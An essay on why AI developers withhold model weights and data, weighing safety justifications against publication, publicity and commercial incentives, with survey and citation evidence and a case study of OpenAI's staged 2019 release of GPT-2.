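# Publication incentives and the decision to withhold AI models and data

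## What gets withheld, and why motives are hard to tell apart

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) who build a new system usually write a paper about it and put online the material that others need to check the result or build on it. Sometimes they publish the paper, or only an announcement, and withhold some or all of that material. The choice of what to make available, to whom and when, is called a release decision. Since 2019 several developers have defended withholding with a safety justification, arguing that outsiders could do harm with the material or that the system could do harm by itself. That reason may be sincere and correct, but developers may also give it in place of other reasons, since withholding can bring them attention, a commercial lead or a private resource from which to write more papers.

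AI research has a tradition of openness, though researchers have never followed it completely. Shevlane describes this tradition in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021. Authors submit short papers to conferences such as NeurIPS, where reviewers judge them on scientific merit. Colleagues also expect the authors to upload their code to a public site such as GitHub, along with the trained model if retraining it would take others weeks of computing. But Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, observed that few labs always publish a system that others can run, and that papers often lack the models, data or source code needed for a straightforward replication (an independent team's attempt to obtain the same result). The reasons are often practical or commercial.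 Shevlane gives the example of Google's researchers, who use an internal set of labelled images that the company does not share. A developer that cites safety may therefore be withholding something it would have withheld anyway.

### What a developer can keep back

Most disputes concern model weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, defines as the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour. Training adjusts these numbers. Whoever has the file can run the model, adapt it and alter its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that once weights are available for public download, nobody can withdraw all the copies or make sure that each one receives safety updates. A developer in doubt therefore has a reason to wait that is unrelated to vanity or profit, because it can release the weights later but cannot take them back.

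Partnership on AI, a non-profit that convenes companies, academics and other groups, points out that a developer can release a model, its code and its training data separately and to different degrees. Code that trains a model on a single processor is less open to misuse than code that runs the same training on hundreds. A team that withholds its training data can still publish a small data set for others to test the result. When a result depends on the exact wording of prompts, the written instructions given to a model, a missing prompt can block replication as surely as missing code.

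A developer can also withhold some of the results. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of releases that show only non-human animals or human silhouettes, from which outsiders learn little about a system's wider abilities or biases. A developer can go further and withhold the paper, or even the system's existence, which may remain unknown outside a small group within the organisation even after training is complete.

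Solaiman places several levels between this silence and full release. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a convening on openness in AI, reproduces her scale: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. With hosted access and programming interfaces, users send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Downloadable releases vary in what they include. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) observes that they usually include the weights and the model's architecture while other components stay private, and that the benefits and risks depend on the exact combination.

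Whittlestone and Ovadya sort the options by content, timing and distribution. On timing, Partnership on AI lists a delay until safeguards are ready, a staged release of increasingly capable versions, a fixed release date announced in advance, a date for reconsidering the decision, and a release that waits for an outside event, such as another group nearing publication of similar work. On distribution, a developer can give access to particular academics, ask applicants to explain their requests, or brief trusted journalists. Partnership on AI claims only that these measures make misuse harder and gain time, and it concedes that they also make the research harder to reproduce. None of them is guaranteed to keep a capability permanently from people who would misuse it.

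### Why sincere people disagree

Some of the disagreement over withholding comes from differing beliefs rather than hidden motives. Whittlestone and Ovadya identify three kinds. People differ over how to weigh the risk of misuse against the risk that secrecy will concentrate power over AI in a few wealthy groups and countries. They also differ over whether withholding works, since a rival may soon build and release the same thing, but a delay of even a few months may give defenders time to prepare. Finally, they differ over what future systems will be like. Someone who expects much more dangerous systems soon may want the field to practise restraint now, on models that hardly need it, while someone who thinks such systems are far off will see little use in practising.

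*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of releasing weights, uses two factors from earlier work by Shevlane and Allan Dafoe to determine whether withholding works: how likely attackers are to learn the same thing without the publication, and how well defenders can use the publication to fix the weakness. The *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement that the test should be marginal risk, meaning how far a release raises or lowers a danger compared with what existing models and other technologies already allow. By this test, a harmful capability can be a poor reason for withholding if anyone can get it elsewhere.

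Other sciences have procedures for such cases, but they don't transfer well to AI. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker before telling the public. Partnership on AI asks whom a researcher should tell about a method for making realistic fake video, since the weakness lies in human eyesight and no company can repair it. Its white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) therefore recommended that researchers discuss the consequences of their work in their papers, that research leaders review those consequences earlier and commend people who identify harms, and that conferences review risk separately from scientific merit. Reviewers could then propose redaction, staged release or access only for vetted people. The white paper also acknowledged that the field did not agree on which research is risky, which leaves each developer to judge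 its own case.

### What publication and secrecy bring

Priority, the credit for being first, gives researchers a strong reason to publish. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022), a review of 164 studies of scientific publishing by companies in many industries, describes science as a reward system that favours rapid disclosure and rejects secrecy. In AI, however, the paper alone can secure the credit, and when it does, priority gives a team little reason to release the weights or the data. A researcher who withholds a paper for fear of misuse can also lose the credit for a discovery, as in a hypothetical case described by Partnership on AI. It suggests publishing a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code computed from the text, which can later prove that the text existed on that date without revealing it.

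The demand for novelty has a similar effect. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) describes a "publish or perish" culture, rising demand for new research and a bias towards positive results. These encourage researchers to release successful work early and leave failures unreported. According to Shevlane, conference reviewers look favourably on a link to code, which adds some pressure towards fuller release. Partnership on AI warned conferences against judging papers by the severity of the risks they disclose, because authors who fear rejection may then play down those risks.

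Labs can attract press coverage by announcing a model, and a safety justification for withholding it can help. Reporters may cover an open model because their readers can try it. A model that its makers call too dangerous to share gives them a different story, which no user can contradict. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that labs choose which results to publicise, and they cite the researcher Zachary Lipton's charge that OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold its language model GPT-2 was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. However, a developer with a striking product can also get coverage by releasing it.

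The prospect of publishing a series of papers is a more direct incentive to withhold. A team with a data set or model that nobody else has can write one paper after another from it, but once the team shares it, better-staffed groups may write the remaining papers first. The incentive weakens as the team runs out of papers to write. It doesn't depend on publicity or on a claim that sharing would be dangerous, although such a claim would be a convenient reply to colleagues who ask for the data.

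Citations and adoption are incentives to release models and data. Researchers cite the tools they use, and a company gains influence over the market when its software becomes the common basis for other people's work. Partnership on AI counts this influence among the incentives for openness. According to Rotolo and colleagues, publishing can also lead universities to study a company's technical problems, at less cost to the company than studying them itself.

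Recruitment gives employers a reason to publish papers, but not necessarily to release anything more. Shevlane shows that advertisements for research posts ask for first-author papers at the main conferences, so an employer that forbids publication hurts its staff's chances of getting their next job. Rotolo and colleagues cite evidence that scientists accept lower wages from firms that let them take part in open science, and that firms pay extra when they restrict publication. A firm can mostly avoid this extra wage cost by publishing the paper and keeping the model's weights private.

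A peer-reviewed paper can persuade customers and investors who would discount an advertisement. IESE Insight's *Why firms pursue scientific publications, and when they avoid them* summarises a study by Stefano Baruffaldi, Markus Simeth and David Wehrheim that tested the effect on investors. Between 2000 and 2010 some brokerage houses merged or closed, and the firms their analysts had followed lost that coverage. Those firms then published more scientific papers, but their earnings forecasts and patent filings did not rise significantly. The papers brought more news coverage and more searches for the company's shares. Since the firms had not caused the loss of coverage, the increase in papers looks like a response to investors' lack of information. The study did not look specifically at AI companies or at what they left out of their papers.

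Companies may withhold research to keep rivals from using it. IESE Insight reports that in May 2023 Jeff Dean, then head of AI at Google, told staff that OpenAI had used Google's published research in creating ChatGPT, and that Google would now keep findings in-house until its products were on the market. A company that sells access to a model has a further reason to withhold the weights, because customers who could download them would no longer need to pay for the service. Fear of blame can also discourage publication. Partnership on AI observes that an organisation may be tempted to err on the side of caution and not publish, even when the research is safe and useful.

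It is uncertain how much each incentive matters. Rotolo and colleagues found little evidence on how the incentives reinforce or replace one another, and Shevlane, after his interviews, had no firm answer to why technology companies fund publishing labs. His possible explanations were prestige, useful expertise, models for later products, a willingness to wait until AI becomes more profitable, and a genuine interest in the science. Still, the incentives favour publishing a claim while withholding the model or data. Publishing brings priority, press coverage, recruits and investors, while withholding protects sales and later papers. A careful developer would make the same choice whenever the model, but not the paper, could cause harm.

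### What withholding alone tells an outsider

Partnership on AI acknowledged in a 2021 white paper that a company may have legitimate concerns about harm, but that outsiders can hardly distinguish these from an effort to protect valuable technology.

Suppose a lab builds 100 models, 30 of which are dangerous. It withholds 90% of the dangerous models, or 27. It also withholds 60% of the 70 harmless ones, or 42, because secrecy attracts attention. An outsider who learns only that the lab has withheld a certain model should put the chance that it is dangerous at 27 in 69, or about 39%, which is not much higher than the 30% chance for any model the lab builds.

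Now suppose that the lab withholds only 10% of its harmless models, or 7. Of 34 withheld models 27 are dangerous, and the chance rises to 79%. The lab treats dangerous models exactly as before. All the difference comes from its treatment of harmless ones, which Bayes' rule for updating a probability makes plain:

P(dangerous, given withheld) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × *h*)

Here *h* is the share of harmless models that the lab withholds. The result is 79% when *h* is 0.1 and 39% when *h* is 0.6. It stays at 30% when *h* is 0.9, because the lab then withholds both kinds of model equally often.

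Outsiders rarely know *h*, because they can't tell whether a withheld model is harmless or dangerous. They know even less about why a lab withholds harmless models. A lab might withhold 60% of them because it wants publicity, because it wants to protect sales, or because its staff are sincerely worried and often wrong, and the calculation is the same in each case. Wanting publicity also doesn't make every warning false, since even the first lab is right about 27 of its models.

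### Five questions to put to a case

An outsider can't tell from the withholding alone whether a developer was worried about danger or seeking an advantage, and has to look for circumstances that would probably differ between the two motives. Five questions help identify them.

1. Did the developer state the safety reason at the time, or only after complaints? A reason that first appears when colleagues demand the data may be an afterthought. Authors can avoid the suspicion cheaply. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models trained on satellite images, found that 39% of the papers it examined released no weights, and it asks authors either to release them or to name the constraint that prevents it. An early reason is weaker evidence than a late one, however, since a developer in search of attention would also speak up at once. Lateness has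 innocent explanations too: in some cases, as Partnership on AI notes, even announcing that a new capability exists could be dangerous.

2. What did withholding cost the withholder? A developer that gives up sales, citations or a lead over its rivals has paid for its caution, and one that sought only advantage would have little reason to pay. The loss can be real. Partnership on AI describes a developer that delays a system to work on safeguards while a competitor uses the delay to launch a similar one without them. Withholding costs little, by contrast, where the developer never planned to release or goes on selling access meanwhile. Cheap caution is not insincere for that reason, but it gives an outsider less to go on.

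3. Does the withheld material match the named danger? If the fear is that strangers will run a model to produce fraudulent messages, then withholding the weights addresses it, and withholding the test results does not. The published part matters as well, since a paper that lets a competent team rebuild the model in three months leaves the withheld weights protecting only those three months. A poor match may come from error, as when, in another of Partnership on AI's scenarios, a student reconstructs a system from the parts that its makers thought safe to publish. Shevlane adds a subtler explanation. Schemes for controlling AI research, he argues, start from what a developer is able to control and work backwards to the risks that such control can address, so that a developer may sincerely stress the lesser danger because it can do something about it.

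4. What had changed when release came? New safeguards, a finished defence or months of watching without signs of misuse would all fit the safety reason. A product launch or the last paper of a series would fit a private one. The awkward event is a rival's release of something similar. It makes further withholding pointless for a developer that feared misuse, and it makes release urgent for a developer that wants credit or users.

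5. Did anyone independent check the danger? When a system is fully closed, as Solaiman notes, only its developer can study it, and the public has the developer's word. Partnership on AI suggested a pool of outside experts, bound by confidentiality agreements, who would advise on difficult decisions. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures for the same purpose, so that labs could not use misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. An outside check tests the danger and leaves the motive open, but it is the danger that decides whether withholding was right.

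Developers often have mixed motives for withholding a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The company kept the weights and let customers use the model over the internet, which Shevlane describes as both an attempt to make money and an experiment in governance. OpenAI prohibited uses such as targeted political messaging and monitored what customers did. The same arrangement let it charge customers and cut off those who misused the model, so nobody at the company may have had to decide which purpose was the real one.

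Motives can also differ within an organisation. Researchers may want to publish a paper to advance their careers while managers want to delay it, for safety or for sales, and the managers can usually prevail. One of Shevlane's interviewees imagined an employer telling a researcher, "I'm paying you $200,000 a year, this is the least you can do". A manager who withholds a model to protect a product may still be keeping a dangerous model from being released.

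## What surveys and citation data show about withholding

A study of a single release decision shows what the developer did and the reason it gave. Surveys can collect reasons for refusing to share from hundreds of researchers, often anonymously, so that respondents gain nothing from a flattering answer. Citation data give a measure of how much researchers lose when a rival publishes first and how much they gain from press coverage. Most of this evidence comes from genetics, medicine and structural biology rather than AI, and it covers concerns about credit much better than concerns about danger.

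### Why researchers say they refused

In 2000 Eric Campbell, of Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School, and his colleagues surveyed life scientists at the 100 US universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. They approached 3,000 people, according to HealthDay's *Selfish Science*, and 1,849 replied, most of them geneticists. Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002) summarises the results, which appeared in the medical journal *JAMA*. Among geneticists who had asked other academics for information, data or materials behind a published finding, 47% had been refused at least once in the previous three years. Only 12% of the geneticists said they had refused such a request. Both figures can be accurate, because one person can refuse many colleagues, and a geneticist who makes 20 requests counts towards the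 47% if just one is refused. Some respondents may also have forgotten their own refusals or chosen not to report them.

Campbell's team asked the geneticists who had withheld something why they did so, and allowed more than one reason. The most common was the effort of producing the material, which 80% mentioned. 53% wanted to protect their own ability to publish, and 64% wanted to protect that of a student, postdoctoral fellow or junior colleague, which is harder to call selfish. These percentages are rough because they come from only about 150 people, 12% of the geneticists.

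Geneticists gave similar reasons for withholding results before publication. *Sharing in Science*, an article in *American Scientist* that appears to draw on the same survey, found that about 30% had done so. Of these, 67% called protecting their own papers very important and 75% said the same of their students' papers, while only 21% said it of agreements with industry.

*Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* describes a separate survey from 2003 of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows in the life sciences. About 23% had asked for material behind a published paper and not received it, and 8% had refused someone else's request. Here too, either people remembered others' refusals better than their own, or a minority of researchers did most of the refusing.

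Stodden (2010), in *The Scientific Method in Practice*, put similar questions to people registered for NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. She wrote only to addresses at American universities, which left out company researchers, and 134 of 593 people replied (23%). Doctoral students made up 42% of those who replied. Respondents rated about 30 factors on a seven-point scale, from very strongly encouraging them to share their code or data to very strongly discouraging them. The table gives the percentage who counted each listed factor as a reason not to share.

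| Reason not to share | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to clean up and document it | 78% | 56% |
| Dealing with users' questions | 52% | 34% |
| Others may use it without citation | 45% | 44% |
| Legal barriers, such as copyright | 34% | 41% |
| Competitors may get an advantage | 32% | 34% |
| Possible loss of future publications | 31% | 36% |

About a third of these researchers worried about losing later papers, but many more disliked the work of preparing a release. Stodden also checked their websites. Of those who had posted no code or data there, 39% mentioned losing future papers from a data set, compared with 31% of those who had posted something. Chance could easily produce that difference in so small a sample. Some had reason to worry, since 53 respondents believed a rival had already beaten them to at least one paper. One respondent said that "data becomes a bargaining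 token" that gives theorists first use of new results and experimenters more visibility.

In Stodden's survey, some 85% of respondents saw publicity as a reason to share code, and fewer than 1% saw it as a reason to withhold it. This is evidence against the idea that researchers withhold to attract attention. However, her respondents were thinking of ordinary conference papers, and withholding the code for such a paper is unlikely to attract press coverage.

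Stodden concluded that researchers share for the good of their community and withhold for private reasons. Her list of factors made the finding about withholding almost inevitable. Every factor she classed as a communal ideal, such as encouraging scientific advancement, is a reason to share, and no factor mentions misuse or harm to others. The closest is the time needed to check privacy and similar restrictions, which deterred 39% of respondents from sharing data. Respondents could add their own reasons, but a researcher who feared misuse would have had to raise it unprompted. Stodden based the list partly on interviews and a pilot survey, so presumably few machine-learning researchers were talking about misuse at the time.

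### When harm is among the answers

An obvious reason for medical researchers to withhold patient records is that sharing them could harm others. In *Predictors of clinical trial data sharing*, a survey of researchers who had published clinical trials, 74% said they had withheld data, or would do so, to ensure appropriate use. Some of these respondents distrusted the intentions of the person asking, and others feared that a second analysis would mislead. A misleading analysis could harm patients if doctors believed it, but it could also embarrass the original researchers, and even honest respondents may not know which worried them more.

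The same survey asked about withholding data to protect trial participants. Among researchers who had published more than 25 articles in the past three years, 24% said they had done so or would, compared with about 40% of those who had published less. This is the opposite of what one would expect if protecting patients were mainly an excuse for guarding future papers. The most prolific researchers may have had more practice in removing names from records. Respondents with industry funding also gave this reason less often than those with government funding (24% compared with 42%), although companies have commercial reasons to keep trial data private. But respondents had little need for excuses in a confidential questionnaire, and they may answer differently when a colleague wants the data.

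*Data sharing statements* (2025) reports that a team wrote to 419 medical researchers who had promised in print to share data on request, and only 137 replied. Of these, 43 were able or willing to share, 49 set conditions and 26 refused. Ten of those who refused cited ethical or legal restrictions, four cited intellectual property, and only three said they were still using the data. Those three make up 12% of the refusals, whereas 53% of Campbell's withholders admitted to protecting their own papers.

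Much of that difference must come from the subject, since confidentiality rules restrict the use of patients' records. The audience may account for some of it, because it is easier to admit self-interest on an anonymous form than in a letter to a disappointed colleague, which calls for a respectable reason. In *Strategies for obtaining unpublished drug trial data*, people who had tried to get such data said that some trial researchers wanted to keep control of it for their own publications and careers, and they had some sympathy for this. But they were guessing at other people's motives, and someone whose request has been refused is hardly neutral. An AI company that announces it is withholding a model also has an audience, so its stated reason is more like those in the medical researchers' letters than an answer on an anonymous form.

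### What it costs to come second

Surveys show that researchers fear losing papers to rivals, but not whether the fear is justified. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured the loss in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Teams deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that normally keeps an entry private until the paper appears. Its records therefore show cases where two teams independently solved the same structure and one published first.

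In *Scooped!* (2025), Hill and Stein found that the losers of these races were 2.5% less likely to publish at all and 18% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. Their papers received about 20% fewer citations, and the effects on their careers were modest. The losers in this study had already finished their work when the rival's paper came out, and a team with several years of work left would presumably lose more.

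Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) examines how competition affects the quality of research. In their model, a scientist who spends longer on a project produces a better result but runs a greater risk that someone else will publish first. The most promising problems attract the most competitors, so scientists rush them most. Hill and Stein tested this prediction using the archive's objective measures of quality. Protein structures that looked more important beforehand drew more competition, took less time and turned out worse. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publication and priority. Important proteins may be harder to study, but that alone would not explain this difference.

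Competition of this kind pushes researchers to publish papers sooner, but it may also lead them to withhold code, since a team in a hurry will put off the cleaning and documenting that Stodden's respondents disliked so much. Haste may also cut short any discussion of misuse. Hill and Stein did not test either effect, and researchers had little reason to claim that the structures in their study posed a danger to the public.

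Stodden quotes an older, more cynical account of priority by the scholar Gerhard Fröhlich. In his view, scientists publish just enough to secure their claim to a finding and include as little practical information as possible, so that competitors gain no advantage. A paper published without its model or data fits this description well.

### A data set with four papers left

A small example with invented numbers shows how strong the incentive to keep data for later papers can be. Suppose that a team has a private data set that will support four more papers, one a year. Each year there is a 20% chance that a rival will make all the remaining papers worthless, perhaps by collecting better data. The team has an 80% chance of publishing the first paper, a 64% chance of reaching the second, and so on. The expected number of papers is

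0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 2.4

Now suppose the team releases the data at once. It gets one paper out, and faster groups write the other three. Release is then the better choice only if its other rewards are worth more than about 1.4 papers to the team. Those rewards might include citations from people who use the data, new collaborators and colleagues' goodwill, and they can be substantial. According to Stodden, the statistician David Donoho released his code and data so early that his test cases became a standard benchmark in signal processing.

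Nobody in this example thinks the data are dangerous. If the other rewards for releasing the data are worth less than 1.4 papers, the team will keep the data whether or not it also fears misuse, so an outsider can learn nothing about its fears from the decision. If those rewards are worth three papers and the team still refuses, this kind of self-interest does not explain the refusal.

The incentive to withhold weakens as the team works through its series of papers. With two papers left, keeping the data is worth 0.8 + 0.64, or about 1.4 papers, so release needs to bring only 0.4 of a paper in other rewards. With one paper left, keeping the data is worth 0.8 of a paper, less than the one paper the team can publish with the release. A team that withholds data to protect its future papers should therefore become more willing to share towards the end, whereas a danger to the public wouldn't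 shrink because the team had published more. Strong competition also favours release. If the yearly risk from rivals is 50% instead of 20%, four future papers are worth only 0.94 of a paper in total, and the team does better to publish one and release the data.

If Hill and Stein's results hold elsewhere, a paper keeps some of its value when a rival publishes first. Suppose it keeps 80%, and the team writes all four papers in any case. Keeping the data is then worth about 3.7 papers and releasing it 3.4, so a reward of 0.3 of a paper would justify release. Teams that believe they would lose everything will guard their data more closely than they need to. For a small team, this belief may be correct, because it may never write the later papers once larger groups have the data.

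Modest rewards can change what researchers do. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, cite a psychology journal that began printing a badge on papers with public data. The share of its papers that made their data available rose from 3% to 39%. Most of the researchers who responded to the badge can't have been withholding data out of fear of harm, because a badge would not have persuaded them to share it.

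### Press coverage and citations

Researchers who want citations have a reason to seek press coverage if that coverage produces citations. Papers covered in the press are cited more, but newspapers may pick papers that scientists would have cited anyway. In *Importance of the Lay Press in the Transmission of Medical Knowledge to the Scientific Community* (1991), David Phillips and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing *New England Journal of Medicine* articles that the *New York Times* had covered with similar articles that it had not. The covered articles received 72.8% more citations in the first year after publication.

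In 1978 a strike stopped the distribution of the *Times* for about three months. Its staff kept preparing an "edition of record", so Phillips and colleagues knew which medical articles the paper had chosen to cover, although no reader saw the coverage. These articles gained no advantage in citations. Editors choosing more important research therefore can't explain the citation advantage that covered articles usually have, and the coverage itself probably caused much of it. However, the strike affected only a small number of articles, and doctors in 1978 had few other quick ways to hear about new research.

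For AI, the comparable evidence comes from social media. In *Tweets to Citations* (2024), Iain Weissburg and colleagues studied more than 8,000 papers that two popular accounts on Twitter, now X, shared between 2018 and 2023. They matched each paper on nine characteristics with one that the accounts had not shared. The median citation count of the shared papers was two to three times as high. This is weaker evidence of causation than the newspaper strike, because the account holders chose what to share. They may have recognised promising work by signs that the nine characteristics missed, and papers with downloadable models may have appealed to them more.

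Both studies suggest that researchers gain from attention, but neither compares withheld work with released work. Supporting the charge that labs withhold models to create hype would require evidence that a withheld model gets more coverage than it would have got if released, and that the extra coverage is worth more to the lab than the citations and users it gives up. Coverage might well be more valuable to a company than to Stodden's academics, since it also reaches customers and investors.

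### What companies and universities release

Stodden's survey left out company researchers, but their papers show how often they release code. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models. Code was available for 69 of them (73%). The share was 81% for all-academic teams, and the statistical analysis implies a share about 32 percentage points lower, or 49%, for all-industry teams. Company researchers probably did release code less often, but the 32-point estimate is imprecise. The sample is small, and the reported standard error is compatible with a gap of anywhere from about 2 to 62 points.

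Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that companies want to protect intellectual property and avoid misuse, which would damage their reputations. The counts don't show how much each reason matters, and they cover code, which companies may publish without the trained weights. But few of the 94 papers are likely to have described a dangerous model, so commercial caution probably explains more of the gap than concern about safety does.

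Company researchers do not seem to view openness differently from academics. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or a similar conference, and 524 of 3,030 replied (17%). While 84% said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said so of the trained model. Academics' and company researchers' answers did not differ significantly. If company researchers share academics' views but release less code, their employers' rules and interests are a plausible cause, although the two studies covered different people and years.

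The survey took place in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages. Zhang and colleagues also asked whether research institutions should have a strong norm or policy of discussing a paper's ethical implications before publishing it. About 59% agreed, 20% of them strongly. Support was higher among those who were familiar with AI safety or wanted the field to give it more priority. A majority therefore accepted the principle behind a safety justification when models could do far less than they can now, so at least some labs that appealed to the principle were probably sincere. But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, so the result does not show that anyone has forgone a publication.

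Neither Stodden nor Zhang and colleagues asked researchers whether fear of misuse had ever led them to withhold their own models or data, and both surveys are too old to describe the field today. An anonymous survey could ask this directly and list both the loss of later papers and harm to the public as possible reasons. Bell and Kampman point to a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to reporting their results selectively, and they argue that a similar survey would be easy to run in machine learning.

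In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five large companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. With credit for joint papers divided among institutions, this research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. But only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk uses and effects such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine and finance. The companies published 8 papers on misinformation and the universities 53, a much wider gap than in their output as a whole.

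Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have commercial and legal reasons to avoid publishing evidence of harm from their own products. That is plausible, but the universities, which have no such products to protect, devoted only 6% of their papers to the same topics. The method could also miss relevant work, because the researchers searched for keywords in titles and abstracts and excluded system cards, the reports in which developers describe a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. A company that studied persuasion but reported the results only in a system card would appear to have published nothing on it.

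They also found some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They mention competition as a possible reason, citing press reports that the company reviews papers more strictly. Another possible reason they mention is the company's shift from pure research to work on its Gemini products. A fall in publications doesn't show whether managers are blocking papers or researchers are writing fewer.

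*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives several reasons why safety research in particular may remain unpublished. Details of a safeguard can help people defeat it. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so publishing it would help competitors, and foreign governments could also learn from it. Researchers may also not want the trouble of writing a paper. A count of published papers would miss the research in the same way whichever reason applied.

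Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, was about better ways to train models on human feedback, a technique that began as safety research and also makes products more helpful. They found no papers on controlling AI systems that their developers do not trust. These counts suggest that companies publish most on safety research that also improves their products, but they can't show what the companies studied and did not publish.

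Academics at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the 2025 edition, partly because the academics had changed the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and the use and effects of their models after release.

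The index does not record why companies withheld information, but safety concerns would explain some of these omissions better than others. A company might fear that details of its data and computing would help others build a dangerous model, but that fear would hardly explain why it does not disclose how people use its product. Companies also have a legal motive to withhold details of their training data. Strauss and colleagues report nearly 30 copyright lawsuits against AI developers, and a company that lists its sources may be giving evidence to the people suing it.

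## GPT-2: OpenAI's staged release of 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research lab, announced GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text a user gives it. The lab published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Other researchers soon accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention. Over the next nine months OpenAI released three larger versions, ending with the full model, so outsiders could eventually check its warnings against the model itself.

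OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), explaining that it had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 had more than ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT, and was trained on more than ten times as much data. It could write a page or more of coherent prose, although it repeated itself and sometimes described fires burning under water. The Verge reported that OpenAI and outside experts agreed that GPT-2 was a very well-executed example of existing methods rather than a breakthrough.

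### From the small model to the full one

OpenAI revised its parameter counts slightly during the year, so articles from 2019 give two sets of figures for the same models.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters, first figure | Parameters, revised figure | Share of full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 345 million | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 762 million | 774 million | 50% |
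| November | 1.5 billion | 1,558 million | 100% |

OpenAI released the small model along with code for generating text from it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions, and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called staged release and offered the two largest versions to selected partners in AI and security. It also published about 250,000 samples of text from each version so that others could work on detecting machine-written text without having the models.

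When OpenAI released the full model in November, it wrote that it had continued with its "original staged release plan", although others had published larger language models since August. The February announcement contains no such plan. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, complained in February that OpenAI had set "no date or plan for final release". If OpenAI had already intended to release everything in stages, it would probably have said so, since that would have answered much of the criticism. The plan appears to date from May, after three months of argument, so the full release in November is weak evidence of what OpenAI intended in February.

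### Who called it too dangerous

OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-2 because of "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam. It did not call the model "too dangerous to release" in the announcement. It described the decision as an experiment and added that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

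The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from headlines. The World Economic Forum published an article by Robitzski (2019), *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous to release*, which attributed the judgement to the scientists. TechRadar used the headline *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release*, without naming who had made the judgement. People still judge later decisions against that phrase, including the 2026 decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview.

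OpenAI bears some responsibility for the headlines. When a lab withholds a model over concerns about malicious use, readers can fairly conclude that the lab thinks the model is dangerous. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, half of the lab's email to journalists was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing such models in general. OpenAI later explained that it had been unsure whether GPT-2 was safe, and had not known it to be dangerous. Miles Brundage, a research scientist at the lab, told The Verge that the announcement concerned both GPT-2 and a broader class of systems, and that "we should have been more precise on that distinction".

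### Journalists before researchers

OpenAI emailed the selected journalists under an embargo, meaning they agreed not to publish before a set time. EFF reported that a few of them also had access to the full model before the announcement. Matt Gardner, a critic quoted by The Next Web, wrote on Twitter that no researcher he knew of had seen the large model, and concluded that OpenAI had "intentionally" hyped the story.

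Brundage said that OpenAI had consulted outside experts about the risks. In the announcement, OpenAI thanked several people for comments on drafts, including Allan Dafoe and the law professor Rebecca Crootof, who both later published assessments of the affair. But the announcement does not mention any outside testing of the model. OpenAI offered the full model to research partners in May, about three months after journalists had tried it.

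Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, argued that scientists who withhold a result, or show it only to certain colleagues or media representatives, may be doing so as a marketing strategy. He reasoned that researchers in the field can become well known fairly easily. A selective demonstration brings some of that fame without exposing the result to people who could find fault with it. Hagendorff did not accuse OpenAI in this passage, and elsewhere in the paper he treated GPT-2 as a serious example of research that could do harm. He also noted that withholding can deprive researchers of reputation and later work. OpenAI largely avoided these losses because it published the GPT-2 paper and kept the credit for the result.

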